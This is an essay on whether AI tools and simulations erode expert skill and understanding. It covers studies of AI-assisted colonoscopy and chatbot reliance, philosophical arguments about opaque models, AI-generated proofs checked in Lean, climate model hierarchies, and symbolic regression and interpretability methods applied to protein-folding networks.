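Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher, before adjusting for differences between patients. The corresponding Polish estimate was 30% lower, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have come to rely on it.

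Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the effect may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. The Norwegian design has its own weakness, because the less experienced doctors were also gaining practice during the study. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

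The one sign of a gain in skill has the same problem. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, published in 2026, in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster in their unaided colonoscopies, while those who found few did not. But good doctors might have improved over three years without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five randomised trials, concludes that AI raises less experienced doctors' detection while they use it, and that research should prioritise their later unaided performance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal.

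### Taking a chatbot away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided the before-and-after problem by assigning people at random. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. One group worked through a set of problems with a chatbot that already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group never had AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on right answers.

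| Experiment | Solved, chatbot group | Solved, control group | Skipped, chatbot group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is inflated because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the chatbot group, where weak participants could copy the answers. In the second experiment they screened people with a pretest before anyone had a chatbot, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap and extra wrong answers for the rest.

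These experiments measure reduced effort and the practice that the chatbot group missed while the control group worked through the problems by hand. They don't measure the loss of an established skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. They don't measure error detection either, because the chatbot had the correct solutions and participants had no errors to catch.

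How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Those who hadn't used the chatbot solved 89%. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the more motivated ones may have asked for hints or ignored it.

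Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts, but two longer trials they cite suggest it might. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, though less so when the chatbot guided them as a tutor. Barcaui, also in 2025, reported a lasting loss among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. These students were still learning the material, so they may have failed to acquire an ability rather than lost one. Their situation is closer to the worry about young forecasters than to the case of a doctor with 28 years of experience.

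### Having no formula to check against

None of these studies tests whether people miss errors because they lack a formula. Doctors recognise adenomas by sight and never had a formula for them, so the colonoscopy results would be the same even if every science had kept its approximations. Liu's participants still knew the rules for fractions after they lost access to the chatbot.

LaCour and colleagues came closest with their story problems. A student who reads that someone's grandmother is 114 can compare the number with a typical human lifespan, and students given such stories noticed more errors. Similarly, a trader who knows that a negative correlation tilts the volatility smile downwards can check a simulated smile against that knowledge. But the length of a human life is knowledge about the world, not a formula. The story wording may also have made students pay more attention and so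 check more often.

A direct test would have to vary separately whether people see the formula and whether they are prompted to check. Researchers could give option traders simulated smiles, some with the correlation applied wrongly, show Hagan's formula to half of the traders, and warn half of each group that some of the smiles were faulty. If the formula helped only the warned traders, the main problem would be not checking. Attention alone would not be enough if the warning helped only traders who had the formula. To measure deskilling as well, researchers would need to retest the same traders after a year or more of working with a network.

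The participants in the studies above were students, online volunteers and doctors. Engineering students took part in a small study of undergraduates described in the University of Pittsburgh's *The Aftermath of Calculator Use in College Classrooms*, but their calculators worked properly. For working engineers, the evidence comes from records of real cases. Werkle and Bock could collect only errors that a checking engineer had caught, so their collection can't show how many went unnoticed.

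## Arguments over whether understanding depends on formulas

None of the studies of calculators, colonoscopy and chatbots measured whether experts could still explain a result, so the dispute over understanding rests mostly on arguments by philosophers and by scientists reflecting on their own work. But these arguments depend on claims about how scientists reason, which can be compared with what happened in option pricing, weather forecasting, protein structure and quantum chemistry.

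### The argument that understanding erodes

Paul Humphreys wrote in 2004 that most steps in many simulations "are not open to direct inspection and verification", a passage that Doboszewski and Elder (2026) quote in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. He later called opacity essential when people's own limits make it unavoidable. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains how Humphreys applied the idea to neural networks. People design a network, but training builds its internal representations, and often nobody can translate these into the terms of a science. A psychiatrist who helps build a model of brain scans can choose inputs that mean something in psychiatry, such as cortical thickness, but a network that constructs its own from the pixels may use nothing a psychiatrist would recognise.

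Part of this opacity may be permanent. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that a network's final weights depend sensitively on its starting weights and training data, and that each adjustment affects the next. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn.

The quantum chemists Hoffmann and Malrieu connect opacity to understanding in *Simulation vs. Understanding*, a set of three essays from 2020. They imagine a researcher who has calculated a molecule's dipole moment so accurately that experimenters have to revise their measurement. A colleague asks whether the dipole moment would go up or down if a nitro group replaced one of the hydrogen atoms. Hoffmann and Malrieu conclude that if the researcher has to go back to the computer to find out, they don't understand the molecule. This test is close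 to de Regt's criterion for an intelligible theory.

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People understand a result only if they can say, without computing it again, how it would change under other conditions.
2. They can say this only if they can follow how the result came about.
3. Nobody can follow all the steps of a large simulation, or translate the inside of most trained networks.
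4. Scientists who replace formulas with simulations and networks therefore understand their results less.

The claim that people must follow every step of a calculation to understand its result is weak. Forecasters can't follow the billions of operations in a weather simulation, but they can use quasi-geostrophic theory to explain why a low-pressure system is deepening. A trader who has never looked inside a SABR simulation can say that a more negative correlation tilts the volatility smile downwards. In both fields, people kept the theory they could follow and used it to explain the simulations' results. Biologists had less understanding to lose, because their theory never let them work out in detail how a mutation would change a protein's shape.

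Hoffmann's own research is a good test. His group tried to predict how silane (SiH₄) would crystallise at pressures above a million atmospheres. They chose 13 possible structures by analogy with known compounds and adjusted them with a quantum-mechanical program. In the best one, hydrogen bridges joined each silicon atom to eight others. Soon afterwards, Pickard and Needs found a more stable structure with a program that starts from random arrangements of atoms. Hoffmann and Malrieu report that such programs have done better than Hoffmann's group whenever the two disagreed.

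The group could still explain the winning structure, which contains the same kind of hydrogen bridge as diborane, a small boron compound that chemists know well. "Why it is such, a human being teaches," they write. They understood the result of their opaque search, but only afterwards. By one of Hoffmann's own definitions, understanding means being able to predict the rough result of a reliable calculation before running it, and the group had not predicted this one.

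Hoffmann responds by treating understanding as a routine. A chemist should guess the result before each calculation. If the guess is right, the chemist changes the molecule and guesses again. If it is wrong, the chemist stops and looks for the physical effect that the guess left out.

This suggests a better version of the argument, in which understanding erodes because people stop guessing, even though the theory is still in the textbooks. Hoffmann and Malrieu quote the chemist Robert Mulliken, who found that as calculations became more accurate, "the concepts tended to vanish into thin air". In the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *100 years of quantum chemistry*, Frank Neese recalls that by 2013 chemists could calculate an entire protein with quantum mechanics, but that they learned nothing new about the protein from doing so. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*,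 expects AI to make this problem worse. Doctoral students learn from their supervisors when to trust a result, and institutions may train fewer students if a machine can do their work in hours.

These, like Sawyer's worry about young forecasters, are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody has measured the decline they describe. Jeannot also argues that readable theories let scientists find errors and know when a theory breaks down. Hagan's formula supports this, since someone who knows it can find a likely fault in a simulation.

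### The argument that approximations explain

When theorists can't solve their equations, they either simplify them until they can derive something or keep them nearly intact and compute the answer for one molecule at a time. Hoffmann and Malrieu argue that only theorists who simplify can expect to reach general statements.

In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), the philosopher Robert Batterman argues that a more detailed calculation can be a worse explanation when scientists want to know why many different systems behave alike. To answer that question, they must show that the differences between the systems don't matter. Taking a limit in which the differences lose their effect shows this, while calculating each system in full detail does not.

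One of his examples is the rainbow. In the simplest account, a ray of sunlight enters a raindrop, reflects once off the back and leaves. The total angle through which it turns is

D = 180° + 2i − 4r, with sin i = 1.333 × sin r

where i is the angle at which the ray meets the surface, r is its angle inside the water, and 1.333 describes how strongly water bends light. A ray that hits the drop head-on turns through 180°. As i increases, D falls to a minimum of about 138° when i is about 59°, and then rises again. Near the minimum, rays that enter at different points leave in almost the same direction, so the light is brightest there. The observer sees a bow 42° from the point opposite the sun.

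This calculation doesn't include the size of the drop, so it puts the rainbow at the same angle in a light shower as in a heavy one. It treats light as rays rather than waves, so it is valid only for drops much larger than the wavelength. In fog, where the drops are tiny, the bow is broad and almost white. Wave theory explains this, as well as the faint extra bands that sometimes appear inside the main bow. Batterman stresses that, in the limit of short wavelengths, these bands follow the same pattern whatever the exact shape of the drop. Simulating the light in one drop would give only that drop's bow, and the next drop would need a new simulation.

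The philosopher Gordon Belot objected in 2005 that the limit is just mathematics, which anyone who knew wave theory could in principle work out without the older theory of rays. This is a fair reply to Batterman's further claim that wave theory alone can't explain the rainbow. But it doesn't answer the more useful point, because somebody still has to take the limit.

Batterman's argument fits meteorology best. Charney left out the fast waves, and forecasters can use the Rossby number to judge where his theory holds. A modeller who ran a simulation with and without some process and found no difference would have shown only that the process didn't matter for the weather in those runs. In protein folding, Ivankov and Finkelstein's middle estimate of the folding time uses only the length of the chain, not which residues it contains. That is enough to explain why longer chains tend to fold more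 slowly. But a protein's shape depends on the details the estimate leaves out, so no argument of this type could have replaced AlphaFold.

Researchers in option pricing and quantum chemistry learned, without approximating anything, that some details don't matter. A share's expected growth drops out of the option price because the hedge cancels it. The power of 4/3 in the exchange energy can be derived by imagining the electron cloud squeezed to half its width. Both results have survived the move to computers, since the SABR equations contain no growth term and Skala keeps the 4/3. So Batterman is right that someone has to show which details are irrelevant, but approximation is only one way to do it.

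### The argument that understanding moves

Other philosophers think people can learn how a system responds without deriving anything. Johannes Lenhard argued this in *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006), using a 1990 simulation by the physicist Uzi Landman and his colleagues of a nickel tip touching a gold surface. When they pulled the tip back, they were surprised to see the gold atoms follow it and stretch into a thin wire. Experiments with an atomic force microscope supported the simulation. The researchers knew the laws that governed the atoms but could not have derived the wire from them. They learned about it by changing the conditions and watching. Lenhard holds that this gives a practical understanding, good enough to control what happens.

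De Regt's account also allows for this, because he holds that a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of the scientists using it. In the 1920s many physicists found Schrödinger's wave equation easier to work with than Heisenberg's matrices, although the two theories gave the same results. If understanding is a skill in anticipating results, acquired through practice, then a program that responds quickly might teach it as well as a formula does.

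The networks that Rensi and colleagues trained can fit a whole smile in less than a second, so a trader could change the correlation a hundred times in an afternoon and learn how the smile tilts. But in the simulator that Reghai and colleagues used, a correlation of −0.25 hardly tilted the middle of the smile. A trader who practised on that simulator would probably learn the wrong lesson and be just as confident in it. Hoffmann and Malrieu warn that mistaken understanding can be as satisfying as real understanding.

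In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists can't understand a phenomenon through a neural network, the obstacle is weak evidence that the network tracks something real, rather than its opacity. She calls this problem link uncertainty. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. Dermatologists already had good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another network, equally opaque, supposedly inferred people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, but it doesn't add to understanding because there was little independent evidence of any such connection.

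The evidence for the learned models in the four fields is uneven:

| Field | What connects the learned model to the world | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Option pricing | Market quotes near the current price | Distant strikes, and any option without a quote |
| Weather | Observations of the weather that followed | Records far beyond the training data |
| Protein structure | Blind tests on natural proteins | Altered proteins that nobody has made |
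| Quantum chemistry | Laboratory measurements and near-exact calculations for small molecules | Solids, for networks trained only on atoms and molecules |

Doboszewski and Elder apply similar reasoning to images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but its data are so sparse that very different images would fit them, so programs have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Doboszewski and Elder would trust a neural network with this work only where other methods provide an independent check, and in that case they see little need to make the network interpretable. They worry more about simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because these are already opaque and a network trained on them would inherit their opacity.

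This is a good account of when to trust an opaque method, but understanding requires more. Weather forecasting has the strongest evidence of the four fields, yet forecasters still have to work out for themselves why an AI model gave its result. Even in Sullivan's skin-cancer example, the explanation of why appearance matters came from dermatology. Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar argument by Helen Meskhidze, that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside simulations of how matter clumps together. That understanding rests on physics that people had put into the simulations and could read. Sullivan is right that opacity alone doesn't block understanding, but in these cases the network extends an explanation that people already had.

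Ratti proposes that scientists control a method to the degree that its behaviour meets their field's standards and that some of them can trace how it reached its result. A biologist copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction has this control at each step. Ratti argues, against Humphreys, that scientists using machine learning still have a good deal of control, and that opacity damages it only for a narrow set of scientific goals. That seems right for someone who wants to know whether it will rain. But Ratti also warns that machine learning can change what scientists aim for. If they stop asking why things happen, opacity will obstruct fewer of their goals, but they will still have lost some understanding.

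### The argument that formulas misled

Defenders of computers can also dispute the assumption that formulas gave scientists a true picture. Before computers, scientists could solve only a few equations, so they studied those and came to think of them as typical. ScienceBlog's *The Limits of Computer Modeling and the Limits of Science*, an opinion piece, compares these scientists to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost. Its main example is Ronald Fisher's mathematical theory of natural selection, which supposedly convinced biologists that cooperation could not evolve, until computer models showed otherwise.

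This is a poor example. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed with pen and paper that a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. His formula is one of the shortest in biology and belongs to the tradition that Fisher founded.

A weather simulation improved scientific understanding by correcting a picture that solvable equations had encouraged. The systems in physics textbooks, such as a pendulum with a narrow swing, mostly repeat themselves, and a small error in the starting point stays small. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simplified weather simulation from a printout on which the computer had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. Within two simulated months, the new run looked nothing like the old one. Around 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré had found the same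 sensitivity in the motion of planets, but few scientists followed it up until they could compute examples. Lorenz then found it in a system of three equations that was simple enough to study closely.

Formulas have also misled people in the other fields, though less seriously. Rossby's formula wrongly predicted that the longest waves would move rapidly westward. Black and Scholes assumed a constant volatility that markets don't have, and banks used the Gaussian copula with correlations that were too low. But people found many of these faults by reasoning with formulas. Cressman corrected the prediction for long waves with another equation, and Obłój found a mistake in Hagan's formula by checking a limiting case. Fitted models have misled people too, if Medvedev and colleagues were right about density functionals. The argument shows that scientists can feel they understand something when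 they don't, but it doesn't follow that a more accurate and less readable method gives them the understanding they lacked.

### Mathematics in 2026

In the four sciences, catching errors is hard to separate from understanding because a formula helps with both. Mathematics used to be similar, since people checked a proof by reading it, and a reader who could confirm every step usually learned something about why the theorem was true.

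A program called Lean now does much of the checking. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program at Lean's core tests whether each step follows logically from earlier ones. Like an outcome check, this requires no idea of why the theorem holds. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with the company's AI model Claude. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

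Lean accepts any correct proof of a formal statement, even if that statement differs from the one mathematicians had in mind. Suppose someone tried to formalise the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defined "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A person therefore still has to understand the statement and its definitions, though not the proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, a paper listed in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026), warns in its subtitle that a Lean check doesn't guarantee the proof written in ordinary language.

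Lean also finds errors only in proofs that someone has formalised. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the collection as ranging from work at the level of a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, to claims that are simply wrong. Mathematicians need other ways to check proofs that have no formal version. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other AI models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, and then reading the argument critically. Idrissi doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

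Better checking would not satisfy the 25 Fields medallists who published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026), on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that companies now treat solving problems as the goal, when it was only ever "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Liu Jia (2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, summarises how they think a solved problem should lead to understanding. The solution usually brings a new idea or method, which mathematicians then explain and simplify until eventually graduate students or even undergraduates can learn it. The medallists fear that this process will break down if results arrive faster than people can absorb them.

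The idea is older than AI. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding", as Collas (2026) recalls. Mathematicians had also met the problem on a smaller scale with the four-colour theorem, whose proof used a computer to check a very large number of cases. Hoffmann and Malrieu note that some purists still don't accept such a proof as a full demonstration.

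So people can be certain that a result is correct without knowing why. For the sciences, this means that evidence of good error detection, such as a weather service's excellent scores, can't show that understanding is intact. But the medallists describe what mathematicians value, and they didn't measure whether anyone understands less than before. Mathematicians had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to begin with, so they may instead lose the learning they expected to do while searching for one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, shares this concern and warns that quick solutions may bypass the failed attempts and tool-building through which researchers develop.

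The sciences also have no equivalent of Lean, because a scientific model, unlike a proof, has to match the world. Lean could in principle certify that a program solves the SABR equations, but not that share prices or interest rates obey them. Scientists in most fields therefore can't leave error detection to software as completely as mathematicians can, and they have more reason to keep theories they can reason with.

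Some mathematicians reject the medallists' argument. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, and perhaps no one person has fully understood it. This is true, but the experts who wrote those pages each understood a part, whereas a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands any part of. In the same post, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, similarly doubts that the profession ever put understanding first.

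Mathematicians also disagree over whether formal proof hinders understanding. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main library, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalising it. That may well be true when they write the code themselves, but formalisation doesn't help them understand when an AI writes 17 million lines of it.

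Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", as mathematicians have long done for proofs of open problems. Hoffmann's group gave a comparable explanation of a silane structure that a program had found. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, thinks mathematicians should concentrate on such reforms because they have far more control over hiring, publishing and training students than over AI companies.

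## Recovering simple models from simulations and trained networks

Hoffmann's group could explain the silane structure only after a program had found it. Other researchers now work in this order on purpose, starting with a simulation or trained network that gives good results and then looking for a simpler model that accounts for those results.

### Simpler relatives of a climate model

A climate model is a weather simulation with oceans, land and ice added, run for decades or centuries. Isaac Held, a climate scientist at a US government laboratory in Princeton, worried that these models were improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), he argued that people understand a complicated system mainly by relating it to simpler ones. Molecular biologists can do this because evolution has produced simpler organisms,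 such as bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and much of what biologists learn from a bacterium also holds for people. The Earth's climate has no simpler natural version, so climate scientists have to build a hierarchy of models, adding one source of complexity at a time.

Held wanted these models to have lasting value. When computers improve, a comprehensive model becomes obsolete, along with much of what people have learned about its quirks. A simple model can last if many groups study it, as biologists study *E. coli*. But groups will do this only if the model is what Held calls elegant, meaning no more elaborate than needed to capture the effect in question.

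He also thought that understanding would help people improve the big models. Many of these models exaggerate a second band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific. Modellers often try to fix such faults by making one change after another. If they knew which feature of the rainfall scheme produced the second band, they could choose their changes better.

The best-developed hierarchy deals with the winds and storms of the middle latitudes. Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *A perspective on climate model hierarchies*, describe its steps:

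| Model | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer quasi-geostrophic model (1956) | Charney's simplified equations for two layers of air, with simple heating and friction | Fast motions, water vapour |
| Held–Suarez model (1994) | Fuller equations of motion on a rotating globe, with simple cooling and surface drag | Water vapour, mountains, oceans, ice |
| Frierson model (2006) | Water vapour and the heat it releases on condensing, simple radiation, and an ocean that only stores heat | Clouds, land, ice |
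| Comprehensive model | Clouds, land, ice and a moving ocean | Details smaller than the grid, which it approximates |

Researchers can use the quasi-geostrophic model to study how storms form, how large they grow and how they affect the prevailing wind. They then check whether an explanation still holds in more complex models. In 2014, for example, Thompson and Barnes proposed that a newly discovered oscillation in the Southern Hemisphere came from storms and temperature contrasts acting on each other. The oscillation looked much the same in dry, moist and comprehensive models and in observations. Since it appeared in the dry model, it can't depend on water vapour.

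Researchers can also remove a suspected cause from a simulation and see whether the effect disappears. The Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet, and one explanation is that melting ice uncovers darker water, which absorbs more sunlight. But the poles of a simulated planet with no ice or land still warm faster than other regions. The loss of ice is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may still add to it on Earth.

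Jeevanjee and colleagues suggest that a simple model whose mechanism researchers have confirmed at each level is "probably what we mean by 'understanding'" for something as complex as the climate. *Quantification and interpretation of the climate variability record* (2021) similarly recommends showing that a process found in a simple model also dominates in fuller ones, since it might otherwise be real but too weak to matter.

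The method has done worst with clouds. Held asked for an elegant model with clouds that respond to the climate, and twelve years later Jeevanjee and colleagues could not find one. Rough approximations have worked for radiation and surface friction but not for clouds. Simplifying the models hasn't settled how much the Earth will warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide, either. Estimates differ just as much when modellers remove the continents or switch off the scheme for convection. In one very simple set-up, changing only the size of the simulated region could alter the estimate by a factor of two.

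Cheap computing has also worked against Held's plan. The blog post *Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies* describes how researchers added a more realistic stratosphere to the Held–Suarez model and others then varied the new version, which made results harder to compare. *The central role of scientific goals in modeling complex multiscale systems* (2026) reports that the comprehensive models became more complex between two rounds of an international comparison, with little evidence that this narrowed the uncertainty about large-scale climate feedbacks. Reed, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Idealized Models Are More Important Than Ever in Earth System Science* that simple versions are becoming difficult to maintain inside the newest modelling systems. Some people are still adding to the hierarchy. For example, *Bridging Clarity and Accuracy* (2025) presents a scheme for the Earth's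 heat radiation that is meant to be both intelligible and accurate.

### Searching for a formula

Modellers can remove the ice from a climate simulation because they wrote it as a separate piece of code. A neural network has no such pieces, but its users can record its outputs for many inputs and use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that gives the same results.

PySR, a widely used program, evolves a population of formulas to fit a table of inputs and outputs. The user supplies the table, a list of permitted operations and a limit on length. The program alters formulas at random, swaps parts between them, adjusts their constants and keeps those that fit best for their length. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) uses PySR to approximate a network that classifies particles. It explains that the program measures a formula's length, or complexity, by counting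 every quantity and operation, so 3x + a has a complexity of five.

The program returns the best formula it found at each length. For the pendulum, the list might include 6.28 × √(L/g), with a complexity of six, and the version with Bernoulli's correction, with a complexity of 14. For swings of up to 30°, the longer formula cuts the worst error from 1.7% to 0.03%. Whether that is worth eight more symbols depends on the user's purpose. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) point out in *SymTorch* that physicists value F = ma even though it omits drag and relativity, because the extra terms would make it harder to read and add very little accuracy.

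Searching the original data for a formula, without a network, is often impractical because there are too many possible formulas. Suppose 100 particles attract one another and someone wants a formula for the acceleration of one of them. The formula combines a rule for the force between two particles with a rule for turning the total force into an acceleration. With a million candidates for each rule, a direct search has a trillion combinations to consider. A graph neural network uses one small network for the pairs and another for the totals. After training, the search can fit a formula to each network separately, which leaves two million candidates. Tan and colleagues recovered the correct force law this way for electric charges, springs and two kinds of repulsion, whereas searching the raw data failed.

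*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) applied the method to the solar system. A graph network learned to simulate the Sun, planets and large moons from 30 years of their trajectories. Symbolic regression on the part of the network that handled pairs of bodies then produced Newton's law of gravitation, and the researchers also recovered the bodies' masses. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the network's design imposed Newton's laws of motion, so the search only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

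The method can also find new formulas. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) reports one for how densely dark matter gathers, and according to Tan and colleagues it outperformed hand-designed models.

A formula can predict better than the network it came from. Tan and colleagues simulated one path of Lorenz's three chaotic equations, mixed the three quantities into a much longer list of measurements, and trained a network on the result. They then replaced the network's central part with formulas. The network was more accurate on the training path, but the formulas had much smaller errors on 200 new paths, probably because short formulas are too simple to fit the peculiarities of a single path. The formulas differed from Lorenz's because the network used different coordinates, but they traced the same two-lobed shape once the team converted them back.

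*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) observes that many physical laws look simple only in the right variables, which are hard to find from data. The planets' paths, for instance, are nearly elliptical when measured from the Sun but complicated when measured from the Earth. The data may also fit more than one law. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) proves that a certain kind of network recovers the true law from complete measurements, but only if no other law could have produced the same data.

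Symbolic regression works poorly with many inputs, so Tan and colleagues had to compress each layer's inputs to a short list before replacing up to seven layers of a language model with formulas. The replacement made the model up to 19% faster but worse at predicting text, and the compression caused nearly all of that decline.

### Reading the numbers inside

A formula that matches a network's output does not necessarily describe how the network computes that output. To study the computation, researchers examine the network's internal states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

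The simplest tool is a linear probe. Let h be the internal state for two residues in a folding network, a list of 128 numbers in ESMFold, and suppose a researcher wants to know whether it contains the distance between them. The probe is

estimated distance = w · h + b

where w · h means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding up the results. The researcher picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the squared error on some proteins, then measures the error on others. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

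A high score shows that the network contains the information, but the network may never use it. Similarly, the spelling in a chemistry paper can show whether its author is British, though this has nothing to do with the chemistry. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may store the distance in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. The researcher also has to decide in advance what to look for.

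Activation patching tests whether the network uses an internal state. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves the state, and inserts it at the same place during a run on a second input. If the output shifts towards the output for the first input, the state influences it. In a variant called steering, the researcher pushes a state in a chosen direction, such as the one a probe found for distance. A random change of the same size serves as a control, since any large enough disturbance will alter the output. Patching can produce combinations of states that never occur in normal use, and the output may then be nonsense.

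With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can look for features without naming them first. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal states from a few ingredients. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained a set of them on ESMFold. If x is the state for one residue, a list of 1,024 numbers with the average subtracted, then

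z = TopK(ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc))

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The weights W_enc and constants b_enc turn the 1,024 numbers into 8,192 scores, one per feature. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the 16 largest. If TopK kept two and the scores were 0.2, 3.1, −1.0 and 2.4, z would be 0, 3.1, 0 and 2.4. Each row of W_dec is a direction of length one in the network's space, so the rebuilt state x̂ is a sum of 16 such directions, weighted by their scores, plus the constants b_dec. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the true state and x̂, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

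The limit of 16 makes the features potentially readable. With 8,192 features and no limit, the autoencoder could rebuild any list of 1,024 numbers even if none of the features meant anything. With the limit, it rebuilds the numbers best when its features represent recurring patterns, such as "buried in the core" or "next to a disulfide bond".

On proteins outside the training set, the autoencoders captured 86–90% of the variation in the residue states. Liu, Fan and colleagues then had a language model label each feature from the residues, or pairs of residues, that activated it most, producing over 8,500 labels. To find out what ESMFold's folding section adds to the protein language model that feeds it, they trained one probe on the protein model's states and another on those states plus the new features. Adding the features improved detection of residue pairs in contact by 0.32 on a scale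 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffled features made almost no difference.

They acknowledge that neither good reconstruction nor a clear label shows that the network uses a feature, so they traced how features in early layers affect those in later ones and tested the links by intervening while ESMFold ran.

### What researchers found inside folding networks

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used patching on ESMFold, OpenFold (which reproduces AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1 (which resembles AlphaFold 3). All three models keep one table for residues and one for residue pairs, and refine both over 48 blocks of layers. The team studied two common shapes, the helix and the hairpin. In a hairpin, the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. They copied the table entries for a hairpin into a stretch of another protein that normally forms a helix,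 and did the reverse. Copying both tables in every block changed the predicted shape in about 40% of some 10,000 attempts.

They then used the successful cases to find out when the network determines the shape, by copying only one table in one block. In ESMFold and OpenFold, copying the residue table worked in early blocks and copying the pair table worked in later ones. Blocking the route from the residue table to the pair table during roughly the first ten blocks prevented the new shape from forming. The networks apparently write chemical information into the pair table early on and compute the geometry there afterwards. Boltz-1 follows the same order, but its early stage takes place almost entirely in the part that processes the alignment, and copying the pair table worked in nearly all the later blocks.

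Information about electric charge passes between the tables. Lu and colleagues averaged the states of positively charged residues, subtracted the average for negative ones, and used the difference as a "charge direction". Without changing the sequence, they pushed one helix towards positive charge and its neighbour towards negative. In all three networks this turned some pairs of helices into hairpins. When they pushed both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms apart in ESMFold. Random pushes of matching size had weaker effects.

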